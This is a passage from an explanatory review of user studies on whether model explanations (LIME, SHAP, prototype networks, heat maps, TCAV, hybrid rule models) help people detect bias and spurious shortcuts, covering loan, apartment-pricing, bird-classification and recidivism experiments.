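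The biographies experiment includes something close to a direct comparison. The concept-based classifier in the table used only how closely Pythia-70M's hidden states matched a set of named concepts. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points higher for people who fit the stereotype than for those who did not. Removing the 55 features instead left a gap of 8 points. But the researchers built the concept-based classifier on a language model that had not been trained to use concepts, so the result is weak evidence about designs like Steerling-8B.

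## Whether people notice bias when shown how a model works

An exact contribution helps trace a bias only if somebody reads it correctly. In most cases so far, the readers were researchers who already knew which bias they were looking for. In experiments with other readers, people often noticed bias when the display named sex or gender as an input, but one experiment found that the same kind of display didn't help them notice bias that came through a proxy. In that experiment, the display also made people's own decisions less fair.

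### Six displays of a biased loan model

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues recruited 818 people online, few of them experts in machine learning, and showed them how a model decided on loans. The model was opaque, and its inputs were age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In a test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven cases, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions.

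About 73 people saw each of six displays, all produced by post-hoc methods. They answered questions about what the model had decided and why, whether it was biased, and how much they trusted it.

| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bar for each input's contribution | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Contributions stacked as steps | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
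| SHAP force | Contributions within a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | How the score changes as one input changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they saw more bias. Trusting it less was sensible, given how biased the model was. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust.

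The poor result for ceteris-paribus profiles matters for additive networks because their shape functions look much like these profiles. For the input "sex", the profile showed directly how the score would change if a woman were a man, yet its viewers perceived the least bias. However, viewers of the other displays had an advantage on the comprehension questions, which asked about the size of contributions. Viewers of the profiles had to work those sizes out themselves.

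Three follow-up experiments each changed one thing. Their effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Adding explicit contributions to the profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means a random viewer of the biased model would report more bias than a random viewer of the fairer one only about 59% of the time.

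The last experiment used the same biased model throughout and changed only the design of the display. Compared with a simpler display, a more complex one lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, while comprehension hardly changed. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer by changing the display, even if all the numbers shown were accurate.

The measure of perceived bias is rough. Two of its four questions are about whether the model uses all the inputs it should and no unnecessary ones, and people can answer these without thinking about discrimination. Participants could also object to seeing sex on the list without reading how much it contributed, and some called even the fairer model discriminatory. Participants' own interests affected perceived bias more than the display did. People who expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse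 them, perceived much less bias (d = −0.98).

### Bias through a women's college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared a model that used a protected attribute with models that used a proxy for it. They took real records of small loans, invented a gender for each borrower, and arranged the data so that 60% of men but only 40% of women repaid on time. One model used gender as an input. Others used the borrower's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges.

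The 350 participants, all in the United States, each judged ten applicants with the help of a model's predictions. Some also saw a bar for each displayed input. The models were logistic regressions, so the bars showed the models' own weights rather than a post-hoc estimate. The table shows the effect of adding the bars.

| Outcome | Gender as an input | University as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1–5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
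| Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Acceptance rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Participants noticed the bias when the bars showed gender, but not when they showed a university. In both cases, they accepted fewer women after seeing the bars. Their written reasons suggest this was because some adopted the model's view of universities, whereas without the bars they relied on their own impressions. One who saw the bars wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Accuracy rose by 4 points when the bars showed gender and by 2 points when they showed the university, but the researchers measured it against outcomes they had skewed against women, so copying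 the bias improved the score.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had accepted women much less often than men, and told some of them how strongly each university was associated with women. Among people who saw the bars for the proxy model, learning both facts raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates by 0.16. This mostly undid the harm the bars had done, but these people's decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither the bars nor the facts.

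An additive model could also supply the missing information by showing how much each input contributes to the gap between groups. Readers would then see that "university" contributes to the gap, even if they did not know which colleges admit only women. The experiment did not include such a display.

### Overpriced apartments

Readable models can also distract people from mistakes unrelated to groups. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. In most of the experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight.

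The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw this formula were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict (the published test statistics imply an effect size, d, of about 0.9). But they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

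People who saw a formula also corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The test statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three of the experiments. In the other experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment.

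An official reading 15 contributions to a welfare applicant's score could overlook something unusual about the applicant in the same way. A disparity between groups is even harder to notice, because it appears only when someone compares many cases.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies using pictures, with 50 people in each. The studies compared two kinds of heat map, which colour the regions that count towards an answer, and two kinds of prototype network. GradCAM computes its heat map after training, while BagNet adds up its heat map to get the prediction. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. None of the models used named concepts.

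In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with the model's explanation and judged whether its prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer chosen from four |
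|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped only a little. At the rates in the table, if a model is right 80% of the time and a user keeps only the predictions that seem convincing, about 85% of those kept will be right. People's similarity ratings also differed from the networks' scores, and their correlation with ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06.

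*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people rate inconsistently. The hidden scores are a limitation here because an analyst tracing a bias would rely on them. But HIVE's researchers simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full explanations overwhelming. ProtoPNet's explanation of a single prediction includes ten prototypes, each with its source picture, heat map, score and weight.

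### Flaws that nobody suspects

Readable models hold more promise for exposing problems that nobody has thought of than for checking a bias that an auditor already suspects, such as gender bias. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in the training pictures of one class, in the form of a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the mark to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class.

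Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group was warned about possible shortcuts, and the other received no warning. Participants saw heat maps, the influence of named concepts (measured with the TCAV method), the most influential training pictures, or only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
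|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heat maps and concepts made people who had no warning less enthusiastic about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. The median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who had the warning and saw the concepts. TCAV measures only the concepts a user chooses in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues left the shortcut off the list, the scores for the ordinary concepts did not show that anything was wrong.

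*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it evaluates the explanation methods themselves, and people may miss a difference that a program can measure. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that, for models that detect hate speech, some explanation methods helped both people and an automatic test detect bias, but others helped one much more than the other. The test by Guo and colleagues showed that a language model is not a dependable substitute for a human reader either.

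These experiments used post-hoc explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about designs that are interpretable from the start. A concept bottleneck would probably have the same difficulty as TCAV, because a shortcut missing from its list of concepts could affect predictions only through leakage. A prototype network can display a shortcut that nobody thought to name, because it learns its prototypes during training.

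### Narrow questions and trained readers

People did better with readable models when they had a narrow question to answer. The untrained participants who corrected the bird classifiers, for example, only had to tell birds from backgrounds. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice that a model treated some cases unfairly. With such a comparison, people don't have to infer a disparity from the feature contributions for one applicant.

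Because the model was readable, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from its formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments on which participants failed to correct the model. An auditor's work is closer to the researchers' than to the participants', because the researchers were examining the formula for weaknesses and did not have to price one apartment after another.

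It is still uncertain whether training helps people notice bias. About half of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had trained a machine learning model, but the median ratings do not separate them from the other participants. Only 22 of the participants in the loan study called themselves experts. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which experts used their knowledge of a field to judge when to trust a model, but also research in which practitioners trusted visualisations too much and dismissed suspicious results. The biographies experiment does not answer the question, because the people reading the model had planted the bias themselves. A fair test would give professional auditors a model with a bias unknown to them and compare how well they found it with and without access to the model's readable parts.

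### Unequal access to readable decisions

Some people may never receive a readable decision at all. Hybrid models decide some cases with short rules and send the rest to an opaque model. For example, a rule might predict no reoffending for anyone aged 30 or over without prior offences, while an opaque model handles the people whom no rule covers. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure how evenly such a system distributes readable decisions. For each group p, they compute the coverage:

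IC_p = people in group p whom the rules decide / all people in group p

The interpretability coverage disparity is the highest group coverage minus the lowest. If the rules decide 80% of group B's cases and 40% of group A's, the disparity is 0.40. If each group has 100 wrong flags, spread evenly over its cases, an auditor could trace 80 of group B's flags to a rule but only 40 of group A's.

The researchers trained thousands of hybrid models on the Florida defendants' records, US census data on income and a larger census survey on employment. In several settings the disparity came close to 1, meaning the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. The disparity was usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one training method, African American defendants generally received readable decisions less often than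 other defendants.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues substantially reduced the disparity on new data, with little effect on accuracy, by rejecting any set of rules whose coverage differed by more than 5 percentage points between groups in the training data. Outcomes often became more equal too. In one method's models of the Florida records, where rules decided most cases, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 cut the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from about 0.25 to 0.18. Equal coverage does not guarantee more equal outcomes, because coverage does not measure what the rules decide.

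Whether a particular person gets a readable decision can also be arbitrary. The researchers compared models of similar accuracy and calculated

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |share of models whose rules cover the person − ½|

If the rules cover a person in 90% of the models, the arbitrariness is 0.2. If they cover the person in half of the models, it is 1, and whether the person gets a readable decision depends entirely on which model the institution happened to train. Limiting the disparity between groups did not noticeably reduce this arbitrariness.
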